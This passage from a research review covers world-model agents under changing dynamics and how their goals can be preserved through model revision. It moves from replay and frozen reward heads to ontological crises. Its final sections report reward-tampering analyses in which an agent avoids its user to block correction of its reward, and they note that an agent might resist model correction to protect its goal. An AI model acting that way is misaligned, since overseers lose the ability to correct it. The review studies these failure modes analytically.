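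They repeated the experiment with the games in reverse order and with six visual variants of a single game, CoinRun. The table gives medians over five training runs. A score of 0 matches random play, and a score of 1 matches an ARROW agent trained on that task alone. Forgetting is the drop in score between the end of training on a task and the end of the whole sequence. Forward transfer compares the agent's average score while it learns a task with that of an agent that learns only that task, so a negative value means the earlier tasks slowed the agent's learning.

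| Tasks | Forgetting: ARROW | Forgetting: DreamerV3 | Forward transfer: ARROW | Forward transfer: DreamerV3 | Final score: ARROW | Final score: DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | 0.12 | 2.26 | −0.19 | 0.61 | 0.55 | −0.03 |
| Atari, reversed | 0.26 | 0.89 | −0.09 | −0.30 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| CoinRun | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| CoinRun, reversed | −0.06 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 1.12 | 0.89 |

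On the Atari games, DreamerV3 finished no better than random play on average in both task orders, while ARROW kept more than half of the single-task score. DreamerV3 forgot nearly twenty times as much as ARROW in the first order but about three times as much in the second. It did unusually well on one game, Frostbite, in the first order, so it had more performance to lose. On CoinRun, where skills carry over from one variant to the next, DreamerV3 had the higher final score in one of the two orders even though it forgot more.

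An agent can also have a low forgetting score because it learned very little. Alyahya and colleagues tested a model-free agent whose forgetting on the Atari games was only 0.19, but its final score was −0.01 because it had barely learned the games.

Rewards in the six games differ in size by a factor of up to a thousand, so the experimenters helped the agents by scaling each game's rewards by a constant calculated from separate runs on that game. A robot facing an unforeseen task would have no such constant, and Alyahya and colleagues expect the scaling to matter a great deal in other settings.

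On the Atari games, ARROW's better retention came with worse forward transfer. When Alyahya and colleagues gave three quarters of the memory to the random sample, forgetting in the first order fell to 0.02, but forward transfer fell to −0.47. With one quarter, the figures were 0.34 and −0.09. The lower transfer may not be a loss of plasticity in the strict sense, because an agent that spends much of its training on old games will learn a new one more slowly even if its network can learn as well as ever. One could test for plasticity loss by taking the network at the end of the sequence, training it only on new data, and comparing it with a fresh network.

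In another experiment, the agents went through the six Atari games twice, with half as much training on each visit. Between the end of the first visit to a game and the start of the second, ARROW's score fell by 0.08 and DreamerV3's by 1.12. By the end of the second visit, ARROW's score was about 2.5 times its score at the end of the first, while DreamerV3's was 73% of its earlier score. Alyahya and colleagues point out that some of ARROW's gain may come from the additional training, because half the usual time may have been too short to learn a game.

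These scores describe the whole agent, and a policy can forget a game that the world model still remembers.

Mesbah and Wu describe two other 2025 studies that also aim to reduce forgetting in world models over a series of tasks. By their account, Liu and colleagues use online world models, and Fu and colleagues use a generative model in place of a replay buffer, so the agent generates old experience instead of storing it. Reducing forgetting is a different problem from deciding whether a failed prediction means the model is wrong.

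### Visible and hidden changes

Keeping old experience helped ARROW, but it seems to have hindered Yang's weakened walker. The difference is probably due to what the agent can see. Frostbite and Boxing look nothing alike, so one network can learn the rules of both and use the picture to identify which apply, and the old data don't contradict the new. A walker with weak motors looks just like one with strong motors until it moves, so the training data contain two different results for the same posture and command.

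ARROW would probably have trouble with such a hidden change. Suppose a robot has spent as long with weak motors as it previously spent with strong ones. Half of the random sample, and so a quarter of all the training data, would then come from the time with strong motors. If the motors have lost half their strength, a model that fitted the average would estimate it at 62.5% of the original instead of 50%. But the old data would be useful again after a repair. Alyahya and colleagues did not test changes of this kind.

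A surprise signal could help here by controlling how much old experience the agent replays. After an alarm, the agent could draw more of its training data from the recent part of the buffer while keeping the old part in storage. Alyahya and colleagues suggest a similar approach, adjusting the split between the two parts when the data shift, but they have not built it. Such an agent would combine ARROW's memory with a detector like CAWM's. It could be tested on the walker by weakening the motors, waiting, and restoring them.

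### Evidence by kind of change

The following table compares the main methods across four kinds of change. "None" means that the studies described so far have no separate result for that combination. Abrupt changes that affect the whole world have the most evidence. Gradual change has the least, even though wear is among the most common ways a real robot changes. The one positive result for gradual change comes from sequences 15 seconds long.

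| Method | Abrupt | Gradual | Recurring | Local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flushing after an alarm (CAWM) | Faster recovery for one walker after severe changes, worse result after a mild one | None | None | Clearing the buffer failed the LoCA test with DreamerV2 |
| Model bank (MBCD) | Detection within a few steps, but high prediction errors in the eleven-model comparison | None | Near its best almost at once when a context returned | High reward in a maze with moving walls |
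| Local forgetting (LoFo) | None | None | None | Passed the LoCA test when rewards changed |
| Partial models | None | None | None | Passed the LoCA test |
| Rule repair (WorldCloner) | None | None | None | Mixed results in grid worlds |
| Exploration bonus (Dyna-Q+) | None | None | None | Found a new shortcut in a maze |
| ReBAL and MOLe | Strongest rivals of ε-WM | None | None | None |
| ε-WM | Lowest prediction error of eleven models, highest return in one control task | Lowest error, for drift within 15 seconds | Lowest error when two settings alternate, with no stored memory of either | None |
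| Restarted Bayesian detection | Regret bound for worlds with finitely many states | Bound carries no information | Bound applies, with no credit for earlier learning | Bound applies |
| Constant replay (ARROW) | Much less forgetting when visibly different games follow one another | None | Little forgetting between visits to the same game | None |

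## Can the goal be left untouched while the world model is revised?

After a motor fault, a robot should revise its predictions about walking but still try to walk forward. This is hard because many agents store the goal inside the model they revise, or in a form that can be interpreted only by using that model.

### Four places to store a goal

| Where the agent stores the goal | Example | What leaving it untouched would require |
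|---|---|---|
| In the networks that predict the dynamics | MBCD | A different design, in which reward depends only on the outcome of an action |
| In a reward head that reads a latent state | DreamerV3 | The same score for each situation, even after its latent code changes |
| In a goal embedding | Agents that practise reaching random latent codes | A code that keeps standing for the same situation |
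| In a fixed function of measured variables | A planner that maximizes forward speed | Working sensors, and a model that can predict what they measure |

MBCD, the model-bank system, predicts the next state and the reward together, so it has no separate goal to protect. When Alegre and colleagues gave the half-cheetah a new target speed, drawn from between 1.5 and 2.5, MBCD treated this as a change of context, as it did a faulty joint. MBCD also predicts the reward from the state and action alone, without using the actual next state. If the reward depends on the distance covered in a step, a weak motor lowers the reward for the same state and action. The old reward predictions are then wrong, even though the operator's goal has not changed.

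DreamerV3's reward head predicts reward from the latent state the agent has reached, which separates what the operator wants from how the agent gets there. The weakness of this design is that the latent state is also learned.

A goal embedding, the latent code of a situation the agent should bring about, has the same weakness. Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier (2025), in *Imagine Beyond!*, study agents that set themselves such goals while their encoder is still learning. The agent draws a code at random and acts until its current observation has a similar code or time runs out. Each encoder update can change which observation a stored code stands for, even though the code itself stays the same.

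The goal can be left untouched if success is defined as a fixed function of measured variables. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Swaminathan, Gondha et al., 2026) defines success this way for simulated robots. In its mazes, a four-legged robot succeeds if its position comes within 0.5 units of the target, and revising a model can't change that test. An agent that plans in latent codes would still need a learned network to read positions from the codes. That network can also go out of date, but it is easy to retrain because the sensors measure the true position at every step. The approach fails if a sensor drifts, or if nobody can express the goal, such as leaving a kitchen tidy, in terms of what the robot measures.

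### Why a frozen reward head can fail

Freezing a reward head to protect it can go wrong. As an invented example, suppose latent codes have two dimensions, and the head scores a code by taking its dot product with the weights w = (1, 0). Walking forward has the code (1, 0) and scores 1. Standing still has the code (0.5, −0.87) and scores 0.5.

If revising the model rotates the latent space by 60 degrees, the latent state for walking forward moves to (0.5, 0.87) and scores 0.5, while the one for standing still moves to (1, 0) and scores 1. The frozen head now gives standing still a higher score than walking forward.

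The rest of the model can still work perfectly, because a rotation keeps all distances between codes, and dynamics that rotated with the codes predict as well as before. Prediction errors in the latent space stay low, so a gate that monitors them would not detect that the agent's preferences had reversed. Training the head along with the encoder could have rotated its weights to (0.5, 0.87), which restores both scores. A smaller rotation would do less harm, because the two scores change order only beyond 30 degrees.

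*World Models* (2026), a survey, lists this kind of latent-space drift as an open problem, and *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives a limit on its effect. If a learned reward function changes by at most L for each unit of distance between codes, moving an observation's code by a distance d changes its score by at most L × d. In the example, L is 1 and the code for walking forward moves by 1, so its score could have changed by up to 1, but it changed by only 0.5.

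The paper also measured the effect while training a language model with a function that adjusts its rewards. Over 1,000 training steps, the function's output had a variance of 0.002 with codes from a frozen encoder and 0.087 with codes from the model in training. The language model trained with the frozen encoder also won more often on a standard comparison test, 90.8% of the time against 87.1%. The drift was large enough to matter, but the variance doesn't show whether any preferences reversed, and a language model is very different from a robot's world model.

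Another option is to freeze the head and keep training the encoder on the head's errors on old rewards, which would push the two to stay compatible. This also has risks. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) describes a robot that learns its reward from demonstrations. When the reward and value losses also trained the encoder, the latent codes collapsed in four of five runs. The reward then no longer separated the demonstrations from the robot's own behaviour, and successes fell by more than half. That reward was still changing, so a fixed one might be safer.

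### Which parts of the agent forget

Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, examined how well the parts of a DreamerV3 agent retain what they have learned over a series of tasks. The agent learned four small grid-world tasks from images: opening a locked door, crossing a room divided by a wall, passing a strip of lava and moving between two rooms. It acted in one task at a time, but its replay buffer kept all its past experience. It moved to the next task when its average return on every task so far had stayed at 0.6 or higher for three rounds of tests, or after 150,000 steps. Nijjer used three random seeds and recorded the predictions in advance.

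By the end of training, the agent had lost much of its skill at crossing the divided room, with returns of 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25 in the three runs. It could still do the other tasks. Nijjer had predicted that the reward head would forget too, and tested this by comparing the average reward the head predicted at moments of success with the average it predicted at moments without reward. For the forgotten task, the difference between these averages was 0.99, 1.06 and 1.01 times its value when the agent finished learning the task. The head also still worked on episodes from the end of training, when the agent often failed, and it predicted no reward for the failures.

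Nijjer concludes that heads trained along with the encoder follow its drift, while frozen heads decay. The experiments directly support the claim about co-trained heads, because the reward head kept training throughout on a buffer that held all the old rewards. The evidence about frozen heads comes from the actor, which Nijjer froze after the first task while the world model learned a second. The return on the first task fell to 0, 0 and 0.07. Nijjer never froze the reward head while the encoder changed, so the claim that a frozen reward head would decay is an inference.

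The test with the frozen actor also ran without replay, so the world model was losing the first task altogether, which is worse than rotating its codes. With replay, the evidence for drift comes from measuring the agent's old action preferences on re-encoded observations. This measure ended at −0.25 for the forgotten task, compared with 4.5 and 2.7 for two more stable tasks.

Another of Nijjer's experiments suggests that replay may limit the damage. The agent stored a frozen copy of its actor for each task and picked one by recognizing the task. When it picked the right copy, all five runs passed every task, although the average return on the divided room was only 0.62. If the world model kept training after the copies were frozen, as in the other replay experiments, then a frozen actor can still work after at least some drift in the world model.

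The agent kept its goal but lost the skill needed to achieve it. Nijjer froze the entire final world model and tried to restore the skill using only imagined experience. DreamerV3's usual actor training failed in all three runs. Imitation learning succeeded in all three, with the agent imagining many attempts, scoring them with its frozen reward head and critic, and training the actor to copy the best quarter.

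Doing this regularly during training, which Nijjer calls dream rehearsal, kept all four skills in every run. It also worked for a sequence of eight tasks. When the agent instead copied successful real episodes from the buffer, it also kept all four skills, but its average return on the divided room was 0.68, compared with 0.82 for dream rehearsal.

An agent can have an accurate reward head and still learn the wrong behaviour from it if its imagined attempts are scored badly. In the lava task, the first version of Nijjer's scoring rule kept counting the critic's estimates after an imagined attempt had ended, so 10–38% of the attempts the actor copied had ended in lava. The corrected rule ignores everything after the predicted end and ranks attempts that collect predicted reward above those with only the critic's estimate of future reward.

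These results come from small grid worlds, with one task order per sequence and mostly three runs per experiment. The rules of each task also never changed, so all old experience stayed correct.

After a motor fault, old experience is partly wrong about how the robot moves, but its records of which situations earned reward are still correct. If the agent flushes its buffer, it has to retrain the reward head as the encoder changes, using only the rewards the weakened robot earns. If the robot keeps falling, this new data will include few examples of a good stride. The agent could instead exclude old experience when it trains the dynamics and keep using it to train the reward head. None of the studies described here tests this.

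### Freezing the encoder too

A frozen reward head still represents the same goal if the way its inputs are encoded doesn't change, so a designer might freeze the encoder as well. In DreamerV3 this isn't enough, because the reward head also takes the recurrent state h as input, and revising the latent dynamics changes h.

*Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) tests how much a similar model depends on that memory. The model's reward head normally reads 272 numbers, 256 from the memory and 16 from the latent code. The experimenters retrained the model on a simulated lunar lander, using a head that reads only the latent code. In one of two runs, the agent learned slowly and never reached the ordinary version's return. Part of the reward may therefore depend on history that only the memory holds. Freezing the memory as well would freeze the dynamics, which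 the agent needs to revise. When Nijjer froze a whole world model after one task, the agent couldn't learn the next one, although Nijjer ran that test only once and stopped it early.

Frozen encoders suit agents that encode each observation separately. Swaminathan and colleagues trained encoders for 50 million steps in a maze, then trained a new policy on top of them for 25 million steps. The final success rate was 22.3% with the goal encoder frozen and 23.0% with both encoders frozen, compared with 25.4% when the policy and encoders were trained together from scratch for 25 million steps. So a new policy can use a frozen representation, but the experiment had one seed and didn't test whether the encoders would still be useful after a fault, since neither the maze nor the robot changed.

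Freezing an encoder can also remove a safeguard, because the encoder can no longer adjust to preserve what the training targets miss. *Frozen Flows Forget* (2026) describes a model of robot manipulation that learns only how the codes of a frozen encoder change over time. Its predicted videos stayed almost still, moved objects in sudden jumps and lost the robot's arm for most of the prediction. The training loss did not reflect these errors. The paper traces them to sparse training targets, about five per 275-frame demonstration, which the model had to match only in latent codes. The repair left the encoder frozen, so freezing alone didn't cause the failure.

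### Storing the goal as an observation

An agent can also let the encoder change and store the goal outside the latent space, for example as an image or a set of coordinates, which it re-encodes whenever it needs the goal. In the rotation example, re-encoding the image of walking forward gives (0.5, 0.87). An agent that scores situations by their closeness to this code continues to prefer walking to standing still.

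Swaminathan and colleagues' method works in a similar way. It stores the target as coordinates and, at every step, encodes both the target and the robot's current position with an encoder that is still in training. The policy receives the direction and distance from one code to the other. This method had a higher final success rate than a standard method on seven of nine simulated tasks, with five seeds per task. This shows that a policy can learn from goal codes that keep changing. It doesn't show that re-encoding the target beats storing an old code, because the standard method gives the policy the raw coordinates.

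Another of their experiments shows how much harm a wrong code could do. They took trained policies for a wheeled robot in a maze and changed only the direction given to the policies. The robot succeeded 45.8% of the time with the correct direction and 0.2% of the time with the reverse.

Re-encoding the goal keeps it tied to the same situation, but a policy trained on the old codes still has to adjust to the new ones. Castanet and colleagues suggest giving the policy a delayed encoder, which lags behind the current one. The codes still change, but the lag makes the change easier to learn from.

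Lillo and Cheney (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Optimization*, apply re-encoding to a large archive of policies. Their agent has no world model. It describes each policy by a code computed from the policy's recorded behaviour. When the encoder changes, the stored codes become outdated even though the policies are the same, and the agent can no longer find the policies it needs. Lillo and Cheney therefore recompute the codes periodically. They also keep a set of reference recordings, called anchors, and train the new encoder to give them codes similar to those from a frozen copy of the old encoder.

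Anchors could help a reward head in the same way. An agent could store observations together with their correct scores and refit the head after every revision. In the two-dimensional example, two anchors are enough, walking forward and standing still. The only weights that give (0.5, 0.87) a score of 1 and (1, 0) a score of 0.5 are about (0.5, 0.87), which is the correctly rotated head. A real latent space would need far more anchors, especially in situations the agent rarely visits.

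The stored observation can become outdated too. If the goal is a photograph of the robot at its charging station and someone repaints the walls, the scene will no longer match the photograph even when the robot is at the station.

### Separating reward from dynamics

Successor features separate the two in the mathematics. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) writes the expected reward for a transition as

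r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′) · w,

where φ is a list of features of the transition and w is a list of weights that says how much each feature is worth. The successor features ψ are the expected discounted sums of those features when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy. The value of the action is

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w.

The reward weights contain the goal, while the successor features ψ depend on the dynamics and the policy. If only the weights or only ψ change, the agent needs to relearn only the part that changed.

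Suppose a robot's goal is defined by a weight of 1 on metres walked and −0.1 on energy used. With strong motors, its gait gives discounted totals of 10 metres and 20 units of energy, for a value of 8. With weak motors, the totals are 5 and 20, so the value falls to 3 even though the weights haven't changed. The critic, which estimates values, shouldn't be frozen along with the goal, because it would still predict 8 after the motors weakened.

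This works only if the features keep their meaning. If a neural network learns φ and a revision changes it, then w is again a frozen head on a changing representation. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) finds that both φ and ψ have to adapt in environments whose dynamics keep changing. Features that the robot measures directly, such as distance and energy, avoid the problem but limit the goals it can represent.

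Other work tries to reuse ψ when the dynamics change. *A New Representation of Successor Features for Transfer across Dissimilar Environments* (2021) treats successor features from an old environment as noisy measurements of those in a new one. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) splits ψ further, into a part that doesn't depend on the particular dynamics and a list of weights that describes them. An agent could then adapt to weak motors by changing only those weights. This works only if the new transition probabilities are a linear combination of the features, which may not be true after a motor fault.

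### The old goal also shapes the model

Even a goal stored outside the model can influence what the model learns, because the agent collects its data while pursuing that goal. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well world models trained on expert demonstrations of one task could plan for another task with the same dynamics. In one case, the demonstrations show an agent pushing a T-shaped block to a target, and the new task is to move around without touching the block. The demonstrations include the individual positions and actions, but some combinations are rare.

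Three models that received the true positions of everything in the scene planned at least as well for new goals that involved only free movement, but worse for goals that required contact with objects. On the contact tasks, their prediction errors often rose by a factor of ten to a thousand. Five models that learned from images had further difficulties, even the one with a frozen, large pretrained encoder.

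Nam and colleagues also changed the action they gave a model while keeping the situation the same. The model's predictions changed less in situations where the experts nearly always took the same action. This suggests the model had partly learned what an expert would do next instead of what each action causes.

In a simple two-room environment, the image models predicted movements more accurately in the new task than in the old one, but produced worse plans for the new task. This is another case in which prediction error was a poor guide to planning.

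These experiments changed the goal, kept the dynamics the same, and did not revise the models after training, so they don't show what happens to a goal during revision. They do suggest that if a robot revises its model only while trying to walk forward, the revised model may work for that goal but be unreliable for others, such as getting up after a fall.

### Separate gates for reward and dynamics

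An agent that stores its reward and dynamics separately could also give each its own gate. The reward gate should compare the observed reward with the reward predicted for the situation the agent actually reached. Domberg and Schildbach instead predicted rewards several steps ahead, so a faulty joint in their walker also raised the reward error. If they had applied the reward head to the state the walker reached, it would probably have predicted the low reward correctly.

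| Error in the dynamics | Error in the reward, given the state reached | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | No relevant change | Keep both |
| High | Low | Changed dynamics | Revise the dynamics and refit the reward head to the old rewards |
| Low | High | Changed task or faulty reward signal | Keep the dynamics and check the reward |
| High | High | Both have changed, or the situation is unfamiliar | Gather more evidence before changing the reward |

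Separate gates can also be more sensitive. For the half-cheetah, MBCD sums the squared errors of 18 quantities, only one of which is the reward. If the other 17 errors stay at their normal level, the reward error has to exceed about 7.4 predicted standard deviations before the evidence for a new context grows. With the same settings, a test on the reward alone would need an error of only 2 standard deviations. MBCD did detect the new target speeds, so the reward errors were evidently large enough.

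A reward gate that never opens protects the goal completely, but the agent can't respond when the task really changes. In the LoCA test, for example, it would keep going to the first target after the reward there had dropped, and earn half the reward it could. A half-cheetah given a new target speed would keep running at the old speed.

The same refusal to revise the reward head is right if the reward signal is faulty. Suppose a broken sensor starts to report a high reward whenever the robot lies down. If the robot revised its reward head, it would learn to lie down, and its reward errors would disappear. The errors look the same whether the sensor has failed or the operator has changed the task. Waiting for more data doesn't help, because a sensor fault and a task change can both last. To tell them apart, the robot needs information from outside the reward signal, such as a second sensor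 or confirmation from the operator.

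## What happens to a goal when revision removes the concepts it was stated in?

When an encoder drifts, the situation a goal refers to still has a code in the new latent space, so re-encoding the goal or refitting the reward head can recover it. But revision can also change which situations the model distinguishes. Suppose a robot's map divides a corridor into four squares, and its goal is to stand in the third. If the robot revises its map to divide the same corridor into five squares, none of them exactly matches the old third square.

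In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) uses the term "ontological crisis" for a revision that removes the concepts a goal was stated in. An ontology here is the set of states and objects in a model. Defining the goal over sensor readings would avoid the crisis, because the possible readings stay the same whatever the model. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the world, and readings are only a proxy for them. He instead proposes translating the goal into the terms of the new model.

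### Translating a goal between two models

De Blanc's models have a finite number of hidden states. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a matrix A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The old model has T₀ˣ and A₀, and the new one has T₁ˣ and A₁. The agent's actions and sensors are the same in both.

The utility function U gives a number to each old state. To apply it to the new model, the agent needs a map φ that turns each new state s into probabilities over the old states k:

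U_new(s) = Σ_k φ(k | s) U(k).

To choose φ, de Blanc adds a map in the opposite direction, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse. He then looks for the pair of maps that comes closest to satisfying these conditions:

- φ⁻¹ T₀ˣ φ ≈ T₁ˣ and φ T₁ˣ φ⁻¹ ≈ T₀ˣ, for every action x
- A₀ φ ≈ A₁ and A₁ φ⁻¹ ≈ A₀

The first condition means the agent can translate a new state into the old model, take the action there, translate the result back, and get roughly what the new model predicts. De Blanc measures the mismatches by KL divergence and reduces their sum by hill-climbing, which makes small changes to the maps and keeps those that lower the sum.

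In his example, an agent can move left or right in a corridor like the robot's, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. The table shows the best map from ten runs, and the last column applies the same map to the robot's goal of standing in the third square.

| New square | Old square | Utility, if the goal was the right end | Utility, if the goal was the third square |
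|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The right end keeps its full utility, as one would expect. The third square has no exact counterpart, so the map gives full utility to the square beside the right end and half to the middle square. This assignment is correct if the operator wanted the robot beside the end, but it may be wrong if the goal was to have it near a certain door.

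The translation also loses some information about movement. The new model predicts that a step right from square 2 leads to square 3. Translated through the old model, the same step leads to square 3 with probability 28% and to square 4 with probability 72%. De Blanc observes that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it, but the middle square of the five comes back as itself only 28% of the time.

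A good translation of a goal can change its utility numbers. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat a reward function as notation for a preference between ways of behaving. Two utility functions mean the same thing if they rank ways of behaving identically, even if they give every state a different number.

The new model's states may also be too coarse for the old goal. Abel and Ho describe a 2021 theorem about preferences that divide an agent's policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Every finite environment has at least one such division that can't be expressed by a reward function that depends only on the latest state. A translated goal might therefore need a reward that depends on history, even if the original did not.

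### Where the translation fails

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large models. He leaves continuous models and cases where an agent's sensors are replaced to others, so the method doesn't apply directly to a latent state like DreamerV3's.

De Blanc's method can also fail when a model is symmetric, because it requires the map to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. Suppose a lift takes a robot at random to one of two floors that look and behave alike, and the robot's goal is to be on floor A. Exchanging the floors leaves every matrix unchanged, so a map that exchanges them scores as well as the right one. A robot that knows it is on floor A could then acquire the goal of being on floor B. In the corridor, the sensor readings differ between the two ends, which rules out a mirrored map. Requiring both models to agree about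 where the robot is now would break the tie between the floors, but de Blanc's criterion doesn't include this requirement.

The method is also least reliable when the old model was badly wrong. De Blanc expects the models to resemble each other because both describe the same reality, but a severe surprise gives the agent reason to doubt that its old model described reality well. The search still returns a map, even if the best one is poor. The agent could treat a large remaining mismatch as a warning. But even when the total mismatch is small, the errors could fall on the states that the goal is about, because the criterion doesn't use the utility function.

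The reference article *ontology identification* gives an example in which the old concepts were fundamentally wrong. An AI's goal is to make diamond, which its designers define as carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. The AI's model treats atoms as indivisible, but the AI then finds evidence of nuclear physics. The sensible response is to decide that a carbon atom is a six-proton nucleus together with its electrons, and to carry on making diamonds.

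If an AI could consider only worlds made of indivisible atoms, its simplest explanation of the evidence would be a giant computer, made of such atoms, that simulates nuclear physics and feeds the results to the AI's camera. The AI would then try to make diamonds in the imagined world outside the computer. Keeping the old concepts would preserve the goal's definition but make the AI's model of the world badly wrong.

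Even the sensible response leaves open whether carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, counts, because the old goal didn't need to specify this. The article argues that such choices are questions of value, so a better method of matching structures can't settle all of them. It also predicts that an AI will face the problem long before it discovers new physics, as soon as it finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds. Retraining a world model could cause such a change.

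### The pointers problem

So far, the goal has been stated in terms of the agent's own old model, but goals usually start in a person's model of the world. John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* argues that human values are functions of latent variables in that model, such as whether a stranger is happy, rather than of what the person sees. People also care about the actual state of the world, not just their estimate of it. Someone who wants a missing friend to be living happily does not get what they want by believing a false report.

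A latent variable has a definite meaning only inside a model, and it may correspond to nothing outside it. Wentworth's example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what a helpful AI should do. An AI that adopts the person's model may predict badly, but the person's values may be undefined in a better model. The pointers problem is to work out what, if anything, a person's latent variables correspond to in the world or in another model.

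Fixing a goal for an agent with a learned model requires linking the operator's concept to something in the model, and linking that to the world. Freezing a reward head fixes only the formula the agent uses to compute reward. Storing a photograph of a tidy kitchen as the goal fixes how the kitchen should look, but the operator may care about hygiene, which the photograph doesn't show.

A goal learned from human ratings can be wrong from the start if the raters misjudge what they see. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an earlier experiment in which people rated videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The raters sometimes thought the hand had grasped the ball when it was only in front of it, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour. Lang and Forré propose modelling what the raters believed, so that a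 high rating would count in favour of grasping the ball rather than holding the hand in front of it.

In their mathematics, the value of a course of events is a weighted sum of its features:

G = Σ_ω λ_ω R_ω,

where λ_ω is how strongly feature ω is present and R_ω is how much the person likes it. The person's rating uses the same R_ω but replaces λ_ω with the strength the person believes the feature has. If the believed strengths vary enough between observations, the ratings determine G completely. The designer needn't know the person's exact features either. It is enough to have a sufficiently rich set of other features that a linear map can translate into the person's, in a way that fits the person's beliefs. Lang and Forré suggest that large pretrained models could supply such features, but their work is theoretical, and they leave experiments to others.

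### Which concepts are sure to survive

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove that some concepts must carry over to a new model. Consider two batches of evidence, such as a robot's first thousand strides on a floor and its next thousand. Their first theorem has two conditions:

- Either batch alone is enough to determine the old concept.
- The new model's latent variables explain everything that links the two batches, so the batches are independent once those variables are known.

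The new latent variables then determine the old concept. Anything that can be inferred from either batch alone links the two batches, so the new variables must capture it. If the robot can judge the floor's slipperiness from either batch of a thousand strides, any new model that fully explains the link between the batches must contain that information in some form.

The result also holds approximately. In one example, the old concept is whether a batch of 1,000 coin flips came up mostly heads, and the new variable is the coin's exact bias. Knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the old concept. A second theorem shows that a concept that explains the link is guaranteed to survive in every such model only if it can also be determined from either batch alone. Wentworth and Lorell call a concept with both properties a natural latent, and give the temperature of a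 gas as an example.

The guarantee assumes that both models make the same predictions about the two batches. A wrong prediction by the old model triggers surprise-gated revision, so the guarantee covers only the parts of the world that the old model already predicted well. In de Blanc's corridor, for example, the two models disagree about how many steps separate the ends. The theorems also show that a translation exists without showing how to find it.

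*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) suggests a practical method in which the designer describes the objects the goal concerns, and the agent matches the description to objects in whatever model it has learned. For diamond, the description might be "things bound to four similar things". The agent could repeat the search after every revision, but a description that matches one kind of object in the old model might match several in the new one, or none.

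### Judging the future by the present reward function

Another line of work protects the goal from the agent itself. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that can change the reward function they run on. An ordinary agent at time k plans to maximize the rewards it will observe later:

Σ_t R(S_t; Θ_t), for t > k,

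where S_t is the state and Θ_t holds the settings of the reward function at time t. If the agent can change the settings, it can raise this sum by choosing settings that are easy to satisfy. *Current-reward-function optimization*, an idea that Everitt and colleagues trace to Schmidhuber, replaces Θ_t with the present settings Θ_k:

Σ_t R(S_t; Θ_k), for t > k.

Changing the settings no longer makes a future state look better. But the agent will act on whatever settings it has later, and a designer has to decide whether the agent's plans should account for this.

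Everitt and colleagues illustrate the choice in a grid world where the user wants diamonds in a goal area, but the agent's initial reward function favours rocks. If the agent visits the user, its reward function is corrected. The agent can also change the function by standing on special tiles. The table gives the best behaviour for each kind of agent, derived by reasoning, not by experiment.

| Agent | What it does about its reward settings | What it gathers |
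|---|---|---|
| Maximizes future observed reward | Changes them to reward both objects | Rocks and diamonds |
| Uses its present reward function and plans for later changes | Avoids the user, to prevent a correction | Rocks |
| Uses its present reward function and ignores later changes | Neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles | Diamonds |
| Tries to learn the intended reward function | Visits the user as soon as possible | Diamonds |

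The second agent protects its goal, including the mistake in it. The third has no reason to change its goal or to stop anyone else from changing it. These results assume that the reward function depends only on the state and affects the world only through the agent's actions. The result for the second agent also assumes that the settings carry no information about how the world works.

The method removes a motive for changing the reward head, but it doesn't prevent the head from being changed. If a training routine refits the head to a faulty sensor, the head changes regardless of what the agent was planning, and the agent uses the new head for planning from then on.

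The formula doesn't translate goals between models either. It assumes that the reward function R can still take the state as input after the model changes. Everitt and colleagues point out that if R instead takes the agent's internal belief as input, re-encoding the same belief can reverse the agent's preferences. The same can happen with a frozen reward head.

An agent that plans for such changes may therefore have a reason to preserve its old predictive model. This is a serious drawback for surprise-gated revision, because the agent could resist correcting its model in order to protect its goal. An agent that ignores future changes has no such motive. Everitt and colleagues note that updating the reward function along with the model would also preserve the goal, but that update is the translation de Blanc was looking for.

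### Should the goal be closed to revision?

The argument for closing the goal to revision is strongest when surprises are often spurious. The detectors described earlier raise false alarms, and some changes in reward come from broken sensors. If any alarm could rewrite the goal, each of these errors could give the agent the wrong task. A mistaken belief about the motors tends to produce further prediction errors, which can lead to its correction, but a mistaken goal may produce none, as with the earlier robot that learns to lie down.

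Prediction errors also won't show that the original goal was wrong, which is a reason against closing the goal to revision. The rock-gathering agent could model its world perfectly and never find out that its user wanted diamonds. Everitt and colleagues say that their methods leave open how to specify a good reward function.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that a goal that is right when the designer sets it can become wrong later, because human values change. Few people would want machines to run today's world by the prejudices of past centuries. The book accepts that letting a utility function evolve is risky but considers outdated values the greater risk. The agent it proposes would periodically redefine its utility function, whether or not doing so scores well under the current one.

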